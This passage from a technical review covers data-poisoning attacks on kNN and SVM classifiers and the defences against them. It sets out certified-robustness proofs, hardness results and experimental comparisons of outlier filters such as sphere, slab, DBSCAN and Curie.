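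Ozbek and colleagues' data split probably made kNN look worse. They assigned individual readings to the training and test sets at random, and acknowledge that readings taken close together in time can end up in different sets. When an attack lasts for many readings, the attacker can therefore add near-copies of the test readings to the training set. A detector based on the nearest training points is most sensitive to these near-copies.

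Unlike the other comparisons, this test used a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the normal data instead of between two classes. It had an RBF kernel. Ozbek and colleagues suggest that it was stable because, like the isolation forest, it summarises the data as a whole instead of relying on local distances. A very narrow kernel would make it rely more on local distances and could remove that advantage. They describe the results as a comparison of particular configurations on one data set. They tuned the SVM but left kNN close to its default settings, including the use of the fifth neighbour. Using a more distant neighbour would force an attacker to add more readings near each attack.

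### Evidence from deployed systems

In all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned the data themselves, including in the two applied case studies in Paracha's thesis. In one, relabelled outliers made up 10% of the public data used to train a skin-cancer classifier. The other targeted a system for sharing radio spectrum in an industrial 5G network, developed for a recycling plant. Neither the thesis nor the other comparisons document an outside attacker poisoning a kNN or SVM system in actual use.

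## Proofs of how many added points a prediction withstands

A proof can cover every attack of a given size, including those that nobody thought to test in an experiment. The proof for kNN is short because each corrupted training point can change at most one of the k neighbours that vote on a prediction. Proofs for SVMs are harder because one changed point can shift the coefficients of all the others.

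### The vote-gap theorem

Suppose label a wins the vote on an input with s_a votes, and the runner-up b has s_b. Let t be 1 if a would win a tie against b, and 0 otherwise. Jia and colleagues prove that kNN and rNN still predict a as long as the number of corrupted training points is at most

⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

This is because each corrupted point changes at most one vote in kNN. An added point can enter the vote and push out one old voter. Deleting a voter lets in the next-closest point, and modifying a point replaces one voter or changes one vote. After e corruptions, at most e votes differ from the clean ones. In the worst case, all e switch from a to b, which leaves a with at least s_a − e votes and b with at most s_b + e, so the gap is at least s_a − s_b − 2e. Label a wins if this number is above zero, or if it equals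 zero and a wins ties. The formula gives the largest e for which a is guaranteed to win. Promoting a third label instead would not help the attacker, because it starts with no more votes than b.

With a vote of 4 to 1 and t = 0, the formula gives ⌈3/2⌉ − 1 = 1. One corrupted point can narrow the vote to 3 to 2 at worst, and a second can reverse it to 2 to 3. With a vote of 3,500 to 500, the prediction withstands 1,499 corrupted points. One more could produce a tie at 2,000 votes each, and a would lose the tie.

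These numbers are exact for an attacker who can relabel neighbours. An attacker who can only add points may need more. If the one minority neighbour in the 4-to-1 vote is also the furthest, the first added point only replaces it, and the attacker needs three points instead of two. In rNN, added points don't displace existing neighbours, so each one shrinks the gap by 1 instead of 2. A 4-to-1 vote in rNN therefore always withstands two additions.

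In practice, the user sees only the votes from data that may already be contaminated. The theorem still applies, because undoing the corruption takes as many changes as causing it. If the vote on the contaminated data is 3,500 to 500 and the attacker corrupted at most 1,499 points, the clean data would have given the same prediction.

The theorem is also consistent with kNN doing badly in experiments. With k = 5, no prediction can withstand more than two corrupted points, and with k = 15 none can withstand more than seven. Paracha and colleagues relabelled up to a quarter of their data, so the theorem guaranteed almost nothing about their classifiers.

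### Certifying many predictions together

For a whole test set, the simplest guarantee is the share of inputs that kNN classifies correctly and whose vote gap is large enough to withstand e corrupted points. This share is called a certified accuracy, and it is a proved lower bound on test accuracy under any corruption of at most e points. It can be far below the true worst-case accuracy, because it is calculated as if the attacker could corrupt the training data differently for each input, when the attacker has to choose one corrupted training set for all of them.

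Jia and colleagues obtain a better bound for rNN by jointly certifying groups of inputs whose predicted labels all differ. An attacker with e corruptions can add at most e votes for each runner-up, and Jia and colleagues assume in the attacker's favour that the same added points count against every input in the group. Removing votes is harder because each training point has only one label, so removing it takes a winning vote from at most one input. The group therefore loses at most e winning votes in total.

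Suppose a group contains three inputs, each with a vote gap of 5, and the attacker can corrupt three points. If ties go to the runner-up, the vote-gap theorem guarantees each prediction against only two corruptions, so certifying the inputs one by one gives a certified accuracy of zero. To change any one prediction, however, the attacker must add three votes for the runner-up and remove at least two votes for the winner. Changing two predictions would take four removals, but the attacker can make only three, so at least two of the three predictions must survive.

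The gain comes from inputs with a vote gap between about e and 2e. Below that range, the attacker can change the prediction without removing any votes, and above it, the vote-gap theorem already guarantees the prediction. Jia and colleagues therefore set aside inputs outside this range before forming groups, which gives a better bound than random grouping.

The argument fails for kNN because an added neighbour also displaces an existing one. A single addition could remove a vote for the winning class from several inputs in the group at once, so the limit on removals no longer holds.

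### Tests on images

Jia and colleagues calculated these guarantees for MNIST and for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They described each image by the directions of the edges in it and set k to 5,000. They compared the results with those of two ensemble methods, which train many classifiers on different parts of the data and combine their votes. Bagging trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random sample of 20 MNIST images. Deep partition aggregation divided MNIST into 2,500 separate parts and trained one classifier on each. Jia and colleagues chose settings that gave all the methods similar accuracy on clean data.

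With 1,000 corrupted MNIST images, or 1.7% of the 60,000 training images, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 higher than partition aggregation's. Joint certification contributed 15.1 of the 22.9 points. These figures compare only provable accuracy, and an ensemble with a weak guarantee may still do well under a real attack.

Guarantees of this size require a large k, because a prediction needs a gap of at least 2,000 votes to withstand 1,000 corrupted points. But CIFAR10 has only 5,000 training images in each class, so with k = 5,000 even an ideal vote would have to include almost every training image of the correct class. Jia and colleagues found that lowering k or r raised accuracy on clean data but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of corrupted points grew.

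Better features ease this trade-off by bringing images of the same class closer together, which makes votes more lopsided. When Jia and colleagues used features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, kNN's certified accuracy on CIFAR10 with 500 corrupted images rose by 43.0 percentage points.

None of these guarantees holds if corruption can change the distances between an input and the clean training points, as an outlier does when it distorts min-max scaling. The features, the scaling and the distance measure must therefore not be learned from contaminated data. Jia and colleagues avoided pre-trained features in their main tests because an attacker might have poisoned the pre-training data, and the CLIP result assumes that CLIP's pre-training data was not poisoned.

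### When the data also determine k

The vote-gap theorem also assumes that the user fixes k in advance. Users often choose k by cross-validation instead. They split the training data into parts, predict the labels of each part from the others, and keep the k that gives the fewest errors. An added point can then change a prediction by changing k, even if it never becomes one of the input's neighbours.

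Li and colleagues start from a training set that may contain up to n added points and check whether removing any n or fewer points would change the prediction, choosing k again for each removal. If no removal changes the prediction, the clean data would have given the same prediction, whichever points the attacker added. The method does not cover attackers who delete or relabel clean points.

Trying every removal is hopeless except on tiny data sets. The version of Iris in these tests has 135 training flowers, which gives 9,180 possible removals for n = 2 and about 410,000 for n = 3. Li and colleagues reduce the work in three steps:

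1. They look for a quick proof. For each candidate k, they take the k + n nearest neighbours of the input and remove n that carry the winning label, which is the most harmful removal possible. If the same label still wins for every candidate k, the prediction is safe. When k = 1 is a candidate, this requires the n + 1 nearest neighbours to have the same label.
2. If the quick proof fails, they calculate how many of the input's neighbours must disappear before the winner can change. They can then ignore every removal that takes away fewer.
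3. They test the remaining removals one at a time. To save work, they update the earlier cross-validation results instead of starting again.

The search ends with a proof that the prediction is safe, a set of points whose removal changes it, or no answer after 30 minutes. The table shows the results on six data sets. HAR contains smartphone recordings of human activities, and Letter contains measurements of printed letters.

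| Data set | Possible added points n | Proved safe | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 (2%) | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 16 (1%) | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| HAR | 97 (1%) | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% |
| Letter | 190 (1%) | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 180 (0.3%) | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 150 (0.3%) | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |

On Iris with n = 2, the method gave the same answers as trying every removal, but took an average of 5 seconds per flower instead of 51 minutes. On MNIST with n = 180, the quick first step produced all the proofs.

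The method examines each prediction separately and may need a different set of points for each, so the result for Letter does not mean that one attack could change 94.4% of the predictions. Letter has about 730 training examples of each letter, so 190 points are enough to dominate the neighbourhood of almost any single input. A violation shows only that the prediction would be different if those particular points were false, not that an attack took place.

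### An SVM as a weighted vote

An SVM behaves much more like kNN when C is very small. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, consider an SVM without an intercept. They prove that every training point has a coefficient of exactly C, whatever the labels are, if

maxᵢ Σⱼ |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1/C

No coefficient can exceed C, so under this condition no training point can have a score above 1 or below −1. No point can then lie beyond the margin, and points that violate the margin have a coefficient of C. The prediction for an input x becomes the sign of Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x), which is a vote among all the training points, weighted by their similarity to x.

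The attacker can therefore change the prediction with the fewest possible label flips by flipping the label that contributes most to it, then the next largest contributor, and so on until the sign changes.

In the twenty-point set, a linear kernel meets the condition when C is at most 0.05. All twenty points then have equal weight in the prediction at +1. This prediction withstands ten flipped labels, because the score is then zero, which counts as positive. For an RBF kernel with γ = 1, C can be at most about 0.098, and the ten points at −1 have almost no weight in the prediction at +1, so flipping five of the positive labels is enough to change it.

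On CIFAR10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some predictions against 1,000 flipped labels (2% of the training set), whereas in an earlier evaluation, partition aggregation could certify none beyond 500. They also found that a single SVM trained on all the data had a much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of SVM, each trained on a separate part of the data.

The guarantee may reduce accuracy, because such a low C may not be the best choice for clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive. It also covers only changes to labels. An added outlier can violate the guarantee's condition when the kernel is linear. For example, a point at −100 in the twenty-point set has a kernel value of 10,000 with itself, while the condition for C = 0.05 allows a total of only 20.

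### Exact answers for small training sets

For larger values of C, the coefficients depend on the labels, which makes the calculation much harder. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) turn it into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They write the SVM's optimality conditions as constraints, with yes-or-no variables for whether each label changes and whether each coefficient is at 0 or C. A solver then searches for the most harmful labels and the resulting SVM together. The method works with any kernel and makes no approximation.

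Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of labelled points. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested neural networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another, and most of their tests used 10 labelled points per class. When such a network is very wide, it behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel.

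As with rNN, certifying predictions together gave a much stronger guarantee than certifying them one at a time. Sabanayagam and colleagues let the attacker flip four labels in a two-class citation data set with 20 labelled papers. No prediction was safe when considered alone, but for every network they compared, more than 40% of predictions were certain to survive whichever four flips the attacker chose, although which predictions survived could depend on that choice.

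Neither of these SVM methods covers added points. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* comes closer, because it lets the attacker replace training points with arbitrary ones inside a fixed region. It considers a linear SVM trained by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the hinge loss on small batches of data, and it encodes every adjustment as constraints in one large program. The solver tracks the most harmful attack found so far and an upper limit on the harm any attack could do. The attack is proven to be the worst possible when its harm equals that limit.

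The classification tests used only 80 to 100 training points. On an artificial set of 100 points, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, its guarantee was still valid but not exact. The results also apply only to one set of starting weights and one order of the training data.

Faster methods are not exact. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates after each training step a range that contains every set of weights the attacker could have produced. The guarantees are valid, but the range can become too wide to be useful. On the small data sets used for exact certification, methods of this kind could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%. Steinhardt and colleagues approximately bound the loss of an SVM protected by a filter, but this bound does not guarantee any individual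 prediction.

### How many labels separate one prediction from another

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, handle much larger data sets by studying a different problem, which is to find the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives a chosen input the label the attacker wants. They prove that this problem is also NP-hard, so they calculate lower and upper bounds on that number.

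The lower bound comes from dividing the training data into small parts and solving the problem exactly for each part with a mixed-integer program. A classifier that fits the whole changed data set must also fit every part, so the total number of changes is at least the sum of the answers for the parts. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label and training a linear classifier. If the classifier gives the input that label, the number of training points it misclassifies is an upper bound, because the attacker could change their labels and the classifier would then fit the data perfectly.

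In a set of 1,404 handwritten zeros and fours, Gupta and colleagues found a 0 that a linear classifier could misclassify as a 4 after only two label changes. The table gives averages over all test inputs for this and four other data sets. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's label after training on the data with the label changes that gave the upper bound.

| Data set | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack succeeded |
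|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| Digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 0.32 | 3,795 | 99% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542 | 33% |

The gap between the bounds is wide, and many of the lower bounds are close to zero. For the census data, the median lower bound was zero, but 5% of inputs had a lower bound above 500.

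On the digits, the label changes produced the attacker's prediction only 17% of the time. After the changes, some linear classifier that fits the data makes that prediction, but the training algorithm may choose a different one that also fits.

An SVM that tolerates training errors can also change its prediction after fewer label changes than the lower bound, so the bound does not guarantee that its prediction is safe. In the twenty-point set, the attacker must relabel all ten positive points before a linear classifier can fit every label and predict negative at +1. A linear SVM with C = 1 and an intercept already predicts negative there after six are relabelled, because its objective allows some loss on the other four.

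### A limit on every learning method

Some inputs are hard to protect with any method. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an attacker who sees the training data and one test example with its true label, then changes up to a fraction η of the training points. They compare the learner's error with that of the best classifier in some family, such as all linear classifiers. The result depends on the family's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an intercept, d is the number of features plus one.

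If the best classifier in the family makes some errors, the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee is proportional to √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that the best guarantee is proportional to dη if a perfect classifier exists. When η is small, √(dη) is much larger than dη, so an attacker can cause much more excess error if the classes overlap.

The simplest case is an input whose label is as random as a coin toss. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner predicts the next toss by majority vote. Even without an attack, no method can get the expected error below 50%. The majority usually leads by only about 100 votes, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can change 1% of the data can nearly always make the majority wrong, which raises the error to about 98%. Any deterministic method, including kNN and the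 SVM as normally used, has a similar weakness, because its prediction must switch at some point and the attacker can push the data across it.

The learner can make the attack much less effective by taking a majority vote among only 100 tosses chosen at random. This sample contains about one corrupted toss on average, while the majority typically leads by about ten votes, so the attacker rarely changes the outcome. Chornomaz and colleagues extend this idea to other families of classifiers by choosing a classifier at random, with higher probabilities for those that fit the training data better. The same guarantee is possible even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance.

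A learner cannot remove the √η term even by randomizing its predictions. Let p be the coin's probability of heads. A good learner must nearly always predict tails when p is clearly below one half and heads when p is clearly above it, so its probability of predicting heads must rise substantially as p goes from about √η below one half to about √η above. The attacker can shift the apparent value of p by η. Somewhere in that range, a shift of this size must change the learner's prediction with probability at least about √η, and the attacker can always choose the harmful direction.

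The theorem is more useful for describing how the damage grows than for estimating its size in a particular system. With ten features and 1% corrupted data, the proved minimum excess error is only about 0.9 percentage points. The proved maximum is uninformative at realistic poisoning levels because it is below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million.

The minimum excess error applies to the worst data for each method, so it does not conflict with the guarantees for individual kNN predictions. A vote of 3,500 to 500 is safe from 1,499 corrupted points, while an almost even vote has little protection. Collecting more data does not remove the minimum if the attacker can corrupt the same fraction of it. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is a single source of data on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample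 sizes.

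## Tests of filters that remove outliers before training

A defender can try to remove poisoned points before training, a step usually called filtering or data sanitisation. To affect a classifier, a poisoned point must differ in some way from the rest of the training data, so Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, treat such points as outliers to detect and remove. But clean points also differ from one another, so a filter strict enough to catch the poisoned points may discard clean ones too.

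### The sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues study two simple filters that measure how far each point lies from the centre of its labelled class. Let μ_y be the average position of the points labelled y, and μ₋y that of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point x with label y only if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

so it drops every point that is more than r_y away from its class centre. The slab filter keeps the point only if

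|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y

which limits how far the point may lie from its class centre along the line between the two centres. A point can be any distance away in other directions and still pass the slab filter, so Steinhardt and colleagues use both filters together. The user chooses the thresholds r_y and s_y. They could, for example, be set to remove 30% of the data, and in a small attack nearly all of that 30% would be clean.

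In the twenty-point set, the class centres are at +1 and −1. A sphere filter with a radius of 1 removes a positive outlier at −21, which is 22 away from its class centre. It also removes a positive point added at −1, which is 2 away. The filter keeps every clean point, because each one is at its class centre. Real classes are spread out, so the radius must be large enough to keep most of their points.

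### A limit on the damage behind a filter

Steinhardt and colleagues calculate an approximate upper limit on the loss of a linear SVM under every attack that adds εn points to n clean ones and gets them past the filter. The argument has four steps:

1. The average loss on new data is about the same as on the clean training data. This is an approximation, which holds if the training set is large and the SVM's weights are limited, so that it cannot overfit.
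2. The loss on the clean training data is no higher than the loss on the clean and added points together, because the hinge loss is never negative.
3. The SVM trains on all the clean points and on the added points that pass the filter. This is also an approximation, because a real filter removes some clean points.
4. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, so this total cannot exceed the total for any other weights. For fixed weights, the total is highest when every added point is at the allowed position with the greatest loss.

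Together, these steps give an upper limit for any choice of weights w:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(w; x, y) + ε max ℓ(w; x, y)

Here ℓ is the hinge loss, the sum covers the clean points, and the maximum covers every point the filter would allow. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the weights that minimize this limit. The search also produces an attack, and if the loss under that attack is close to the limit, the limit is nearly exact.

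For the twenty-point set with one added point and no intercept, suppose the filter allows positive points as far left as −R and negative points as far right as +R. At w = 1, the clean points have no loss and the added point has a loss of at most 1 + R. Since ε is 5%, the limit is 0.05(1 + R), or 0.15 for R = 2. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 15% of the clean points, or three, can be misclassified when R = 2. None are, because a single outlier cannot reverse this SVM until R exceeds 20. Once R reaches 19, the limit is at least 1 and no longer rules out misclassifying every clean point.

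### Results when the true centres are known

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which no real defender would know. If an attack succeeds even then, a realistic version of the filter is unlikely to stop it. The attacker knew the clean data, the filter and its thresholds.

The table shows the highest test error found. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For each of these two datasets, the attacker added points equal in number to 30% of the clean set. IMDB contains 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and the attacker added only 3%.

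| Data set | Features | Error on clean data | True centres | Estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 784 | 1% | 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 2,048 | 1% | 4% | 22% |
| IMDB | 89,527 | 12% | 23% | Not tested |

For the image data with true centres, the calculated limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, so no untried attack could do much better if the two approximations hold. For the reviews, the limit was far above the damage that Steinhardt and colleagues achieved. Each feature records whether a word is present, but the calculation allowed fractions of a word, which a real review cannot contain.

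The IMDB attack succeeded because the data has many features and overlapping classes, which leave a lot of room for falsely labelled points inside the filter. Suppose the features are independent, each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the class centres are 4 apart. With two features, a sphere that keeps 70% of a class has a radius of about 1.6, so the filter removes a falsely labelled point at the other class's centre. With 100 features, small differences add up and the radius must be about 10.3 to keep the same share of the class, so the false point, still only 4 away, passes easily.

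The slab filter still removes this false point, because 70% of the class lies within about 1.0 of its centre along the line between the centres. But if the centres are only 0.5 apart, the point passes the slab filter too. Most words in IMDB have little to do with whether a review is positive, so they widen the region the filter must allow without moving the class centres apart.

### Centres estimated from contaminated data

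A real defender has to estimate the class centres, often from data that already contain the attacker's points. As the table shows, estimating the centres made the same filters much weaker. With 30% added data, the error on MNIST-1-7 rose to 40%, compared with a limit of 7% when the filters used the true centres. Small attacks were less of a problem, as the average training loss on MNIST-1-7 stayed at or below 0.12 with at most 5% added data.

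The filter is weak because it uses an average as its centre. In the twenty-point set, one positive outlier at −21 moves the average of the positive class from +1 to −1. A sphere filter with a radius of 1 would remove all ten clean positive points along with the outlier. The median of the eleven positive points is still +1, so a filter centred on the median would remove only the outlier. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude that outlier removal must itself be robust to attack.

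Another solution is to calculate the centres from a small set of trusted data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) tested this with a logistic regression model that updated its weights after each new example. The attacker knew the filter and its threshold but could not influence the centres.

With trusted centres, a strict slab filter can make some attacks impossible, however many points the attacker adds. For example, a linear SVM without an intercept has the weight vector w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no coefficient αᵢ is negative. In the twenty-point set, a filter that allows positive points only between 0 and 2, and negative points only between −2 and 0, makes every term in this sum zero or positive, so the attacker cannot make the weight negative. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression.

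They also tested the filters on four data sets, with the attacker supplying 10% of all examples. The slab filter worked best on every data set, and a simple limit on the length of each example worked worst. The error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters removed so many clean examples that the classifier learned too slowly. Film reviews were again the hardest data to protect, and a breast cancer data set with only nine features was the easiest.

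*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that several common filters can fail against attacks designed to evade them. A filter's success against an attacker who does not know about it is therefore only weak evidence that the filter is secure.

### Cleaning by neighbour votes

In 1972, Dennis Wilson proposed removing every training point whose label disagrees with the majority of its k nearest neighbours. The remaining points can train any classifier, including kNN. On the twenty-point set with k = 3, this rule removes a positive outlier at −21 because its three nearest neighbours are all negative. It also removes a single positive point added at −1. It keeps a correctly labelled outlier at +30, which could still distort min-max scaling.

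The rule works well against scattered false labels but fails where false labels form a local majority, because it then removes the correct points instead.

The rule also removes many clean points where the classes overlap. Suppose that 70% of the points in some region are positive and 30% are negative, all with correct labels. With k = 3, the rule removes about 39% of these points. This may do little harm, because about 89% of the remaining points are positive and the best prediction there was already positive. Small classes are at greater risk. In a two-class problem with k = 7, a class with four or fewer points disappears, because at most three of each point's seven neighbours can belong to the same class.

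*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* proposes a defence that relabels points instead of removing them. If a large enough share of a point's neighbours have the same label, the defence gives the point that label. The training set stays the same size, but the defence can mislabel a genuine point in an unusual position.

Paracha's thesis proposes SecureLearn, which combines repair and removal. It first gives each point the most common label among its seven nearest neighbours if at least 40% of them have that label. It then removes points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Finally, it adds slightly altered copies of some training points to make the classifier less sensitive to small changes.

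Paracha tested SecureLearn on random forests, decision trees, naive Bayes and neural networks, but not on kNN or SVMs. The three attacks used relabelled outliers, random false labels, and copies of one class's points with another class's label. The poisoning level was between 10% and 20%. The attacker did not know the classifier's settings, and Paracha did not adapt the attacks to SecureLearn.

The results are hard to interpret. According to the thesis, SecureLearn detected at least half of the poisoned points, but its results table includes rates as low as 44.7%. The share of points it corrected ranged from 16% to 100%. With random false labels on MNIST, the detection rate was at least 96% for naive Bayes but at most 64% for the decision tree. The cleaning steps do not use the classifier, so such a large difference suggests that the rates also measure something besides detection.

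SecureLearn's advantage over simple label repair was small in some tests. With 20% relabelled outliers on MNIST, average recall across the digits for a random forest was 84.2% with SecureLearn and 82.2% with label repair. For a decision tree, the figures were 78.2% and 78.1%. With 10% relabelled outliers, label repair did slightly better for the decision tree. Paracha also compared SecureLearn with a filter that removes points if they lower accuracy, but that filter's random forest results in the table are identical for IRIS and MNIST, probably because of a copying error.

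The thesis does not report how many clean points SecureLearn removed or wrongly relabelled. It reports that the whole method reduced accuracy by 3% on average.

### Why finding the best points to remove is hard

A defender could try to find the points whose removal lets an SVM separate the remaining data with the widest margin. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) prove in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* that this problem is NP-hard when the number of features is not fixed.

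The result holds even for a one-class SVM, which separates a single set of points from the origin. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical clauses can all be true at once. Each clause has three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", at least one of which must hold.

Ding and colleagues show that an efficient method for finding the best removals would also solve 3-SAT. They represent each 3-SAT variable by two opposite points, one for true and one for false. No boundary can separate both points from the origin, so the defender must remove one from every pair, which uses up all the allowed removals. Each clause becomes another point, which the defender therefore has to keep. Its position allows the required margin exactly when at least one of the clause's three conditions holds.

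Unless P = NP, the proof also rules out any efficient method that can get as close to the widest margin as the user wants with a running time that grows only moderately with the required precision. It does not rule out efficient methods that get within a fixed percentage of that margin. The proof concerns the worst possible data, so a simple filter may still work well on ordinary data.

### Keeping only the dense regions

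Ding and colleagues therefore used DBSCAN, a standard method for finding clusters. A point is a core point if more than a set number of points lie within a distance r of it. Core points within r of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within r of them. All remaining points are outliers. The filter runs DBSCAN on each labelled class separately and keeps only the largest cluster from each.

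They prove that the filter removes every added point and no clean ones if certain conditions hold. Each added point must be more than a distance δ from the region containing the clean data of the class it is labelled with. That region must be connected and have a smooth edge, and the clean data must fill it densely. The number of clean points required grows at least in proportion to (Δ/δ)^ρ, where Δ is the region's diameter and ρ is the intrinsic dimension, which describes how quickly the data spread out as the distance grows.

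The intrinsic dimension can be much smaller than the number of features. For example, points on a flat surface have an intrinsic dimension of about 2, even if each has 100 features. If Δ is ten times δ, the factor (Δ/δ)^ρ is 100 when ρ = 2 and ten billion when ρ = 10. Ding and colleagues consider their requirement too strict for practical use, since a filter can be useful without removing every added point.

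The DBSCAN filter was compared with four others on three public data sets, with attacker's points equal to 4–10% of the clean set. The table shows the F1 scores for detecting these points when they equalled 10% of the clean set. The first number in each pair is for an attack that flips labels, and the number after the slash is for one that adds optimised points. The loss filter removes points that the classifier fits badly, and the neighbour-distance filter removes points far from their nearest neighbours.

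| Filter | Letter | Mushrooms | Satimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Sphere | 0.60 / below 0.1 | 0.40 / 0.69 | 0.98 / 0.85 |
| Slab | below 0.1 / below 0.1 | below 0.1 / 0.30 | below 0.1 / below 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.59 / below 0.1 | below 0.1 / below 0.1 | 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Neighbour distance | below 0.1 / below 0.1 | below 0.1 / below 0.1 | below 0.1 / 0.18 |

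DBSCAN also gave both linear and RBF SVMs considerably better accuracy than the other defences. However, Ding and colleagues chose r so that the filter would remove exactly as many points as the attacker had added. A real defender does not know this number and has to estimate it. If the estimate is too high, the filter removes clean points, and if it is too low, some of the attacker's points remain.

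Because the filter removed as many points as had been added, it removed one clean point for each added point it missed. An F1 score of 0.87 therefore means that it missed about 13% of the added points and removed about 1.3% of the clean points. It could remove a much larger share of the clean points from a class made up of several separate groups, since it keeps only the largest group.

Ding and colleagues did not adapt either attack to DBSCAN. On artificial data with 100 features, most of the defences became much less accurate as the intrinsic dimension rose. Varying the number of features between 50 and 200 had less effect.

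### Curie

*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016), an earlier filter, also uses DBSCAN, but to find false labels inside a cluster. It first clusters the training points by their features alone. It then adds the label to each point as an extra coordinate, multiplied by a weight ω, and calculates the point's average squared distance from other points in its cluster. A falsely labelled point may have ordinary features, but its label increases its distance from most of its cluster. Curie removes the points whose average distance is unusually large.

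Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on a linear SVM with C = 1, trained on 2,500 MNIST images to distinguish 0 from 1. The attacker added images produced by Biggio and colleagues' gradient search. The table gives the number of added images relative to the size of the clean set.

| Added images | Accuracy without Curie | Accuracy with Curie |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
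| 2% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| 3% | 93.4% | 99.1% |
| 4% | 90.5% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 85.1% | 99.0% |

On clean data, Curie reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Laishram and Phoha do not report how many clean images it removed. Their threshold of 1.645 standard deviations above the mean would remove about 5% of the points if the distances were normally distributed, with or without an attack. Losing 5% of the images has little effect on accuracy when the two digits are as easy to distinguish as 0 and 1.

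The benefit may be slightly smaller than the table suggests. Laishram and Phoha measured accuracy by cross-validation and do not say whether they left the attacker's images out of the test data. If they kept those images in, the false labels could account for up to about 5 of the 14 points of accuracy lost without Curie at the highest poisoning level.

Curie's results also depend on the weight ω. With 2% added images, accuracy was about 99% for every tested weight from 100 to 5,000, which fits Laishram and Phoha's description of Curie as not very sensitive to ω. But accuracy was 94.8% with a weight of 1 and 91.7% with a weight of 10,000, both worse than with no filter.

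Curie was less effective with three digits than with two, but it still raised accuracy from 91.8% to 96.1% when the added images equalled 2.8% of the clean set. The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the SVM's settings but did not try to evade Curie. The paper does not explain how Curie scores a point that belongs to no cluster, so its effect on isolated outliers is unclear.

### Filters that look for crowded points

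Some poisoned points are suspicious because they are too close to other points. In the shortcut attack by Cinà and colleagues, also known as Beta Poisoning, the falsely labelled points form a tight group near the centre of the other class. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* uses this pattern in four filters:

- The proximity filter flags points whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually small.
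- The neighbourhood comparison filter finds the most common label among a point's nearest neighbours, then among twice as many neighbours, and flags the point if the two labels differ. The closest neighbours of an added point are mostly other added points, while the wider neighbourhood consists mainly of genuine ones.
- The mean distance filter flags points that are too close to the centre of the class they are not labelled as.
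- The clustering filter uses the same distances, but divides them into groups and flags the closest group.

The tests used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10, at a poisoning level of 20%. The proximity and mean distance filters found every added point and flagged no clean ones. The clustering filter did the same on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 about 5% of the points it flagged were clean. The neighbourhood comparison filter found nearly all the added points but also flagged about a fifth of the clean MNIST images. Many clean points near the decision boundary also have different majority labels in their closer and wider neighbourhoods.

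The perfect scores depended on thresholds chosen with knowledge of which points had been added. The proximity filter worked best with a threshold between 3 and 5. A lower threshold missed added points, while a higher one flagged more clean images. Using the mean distance and clustering filters also requires knowing which class the attack targets.

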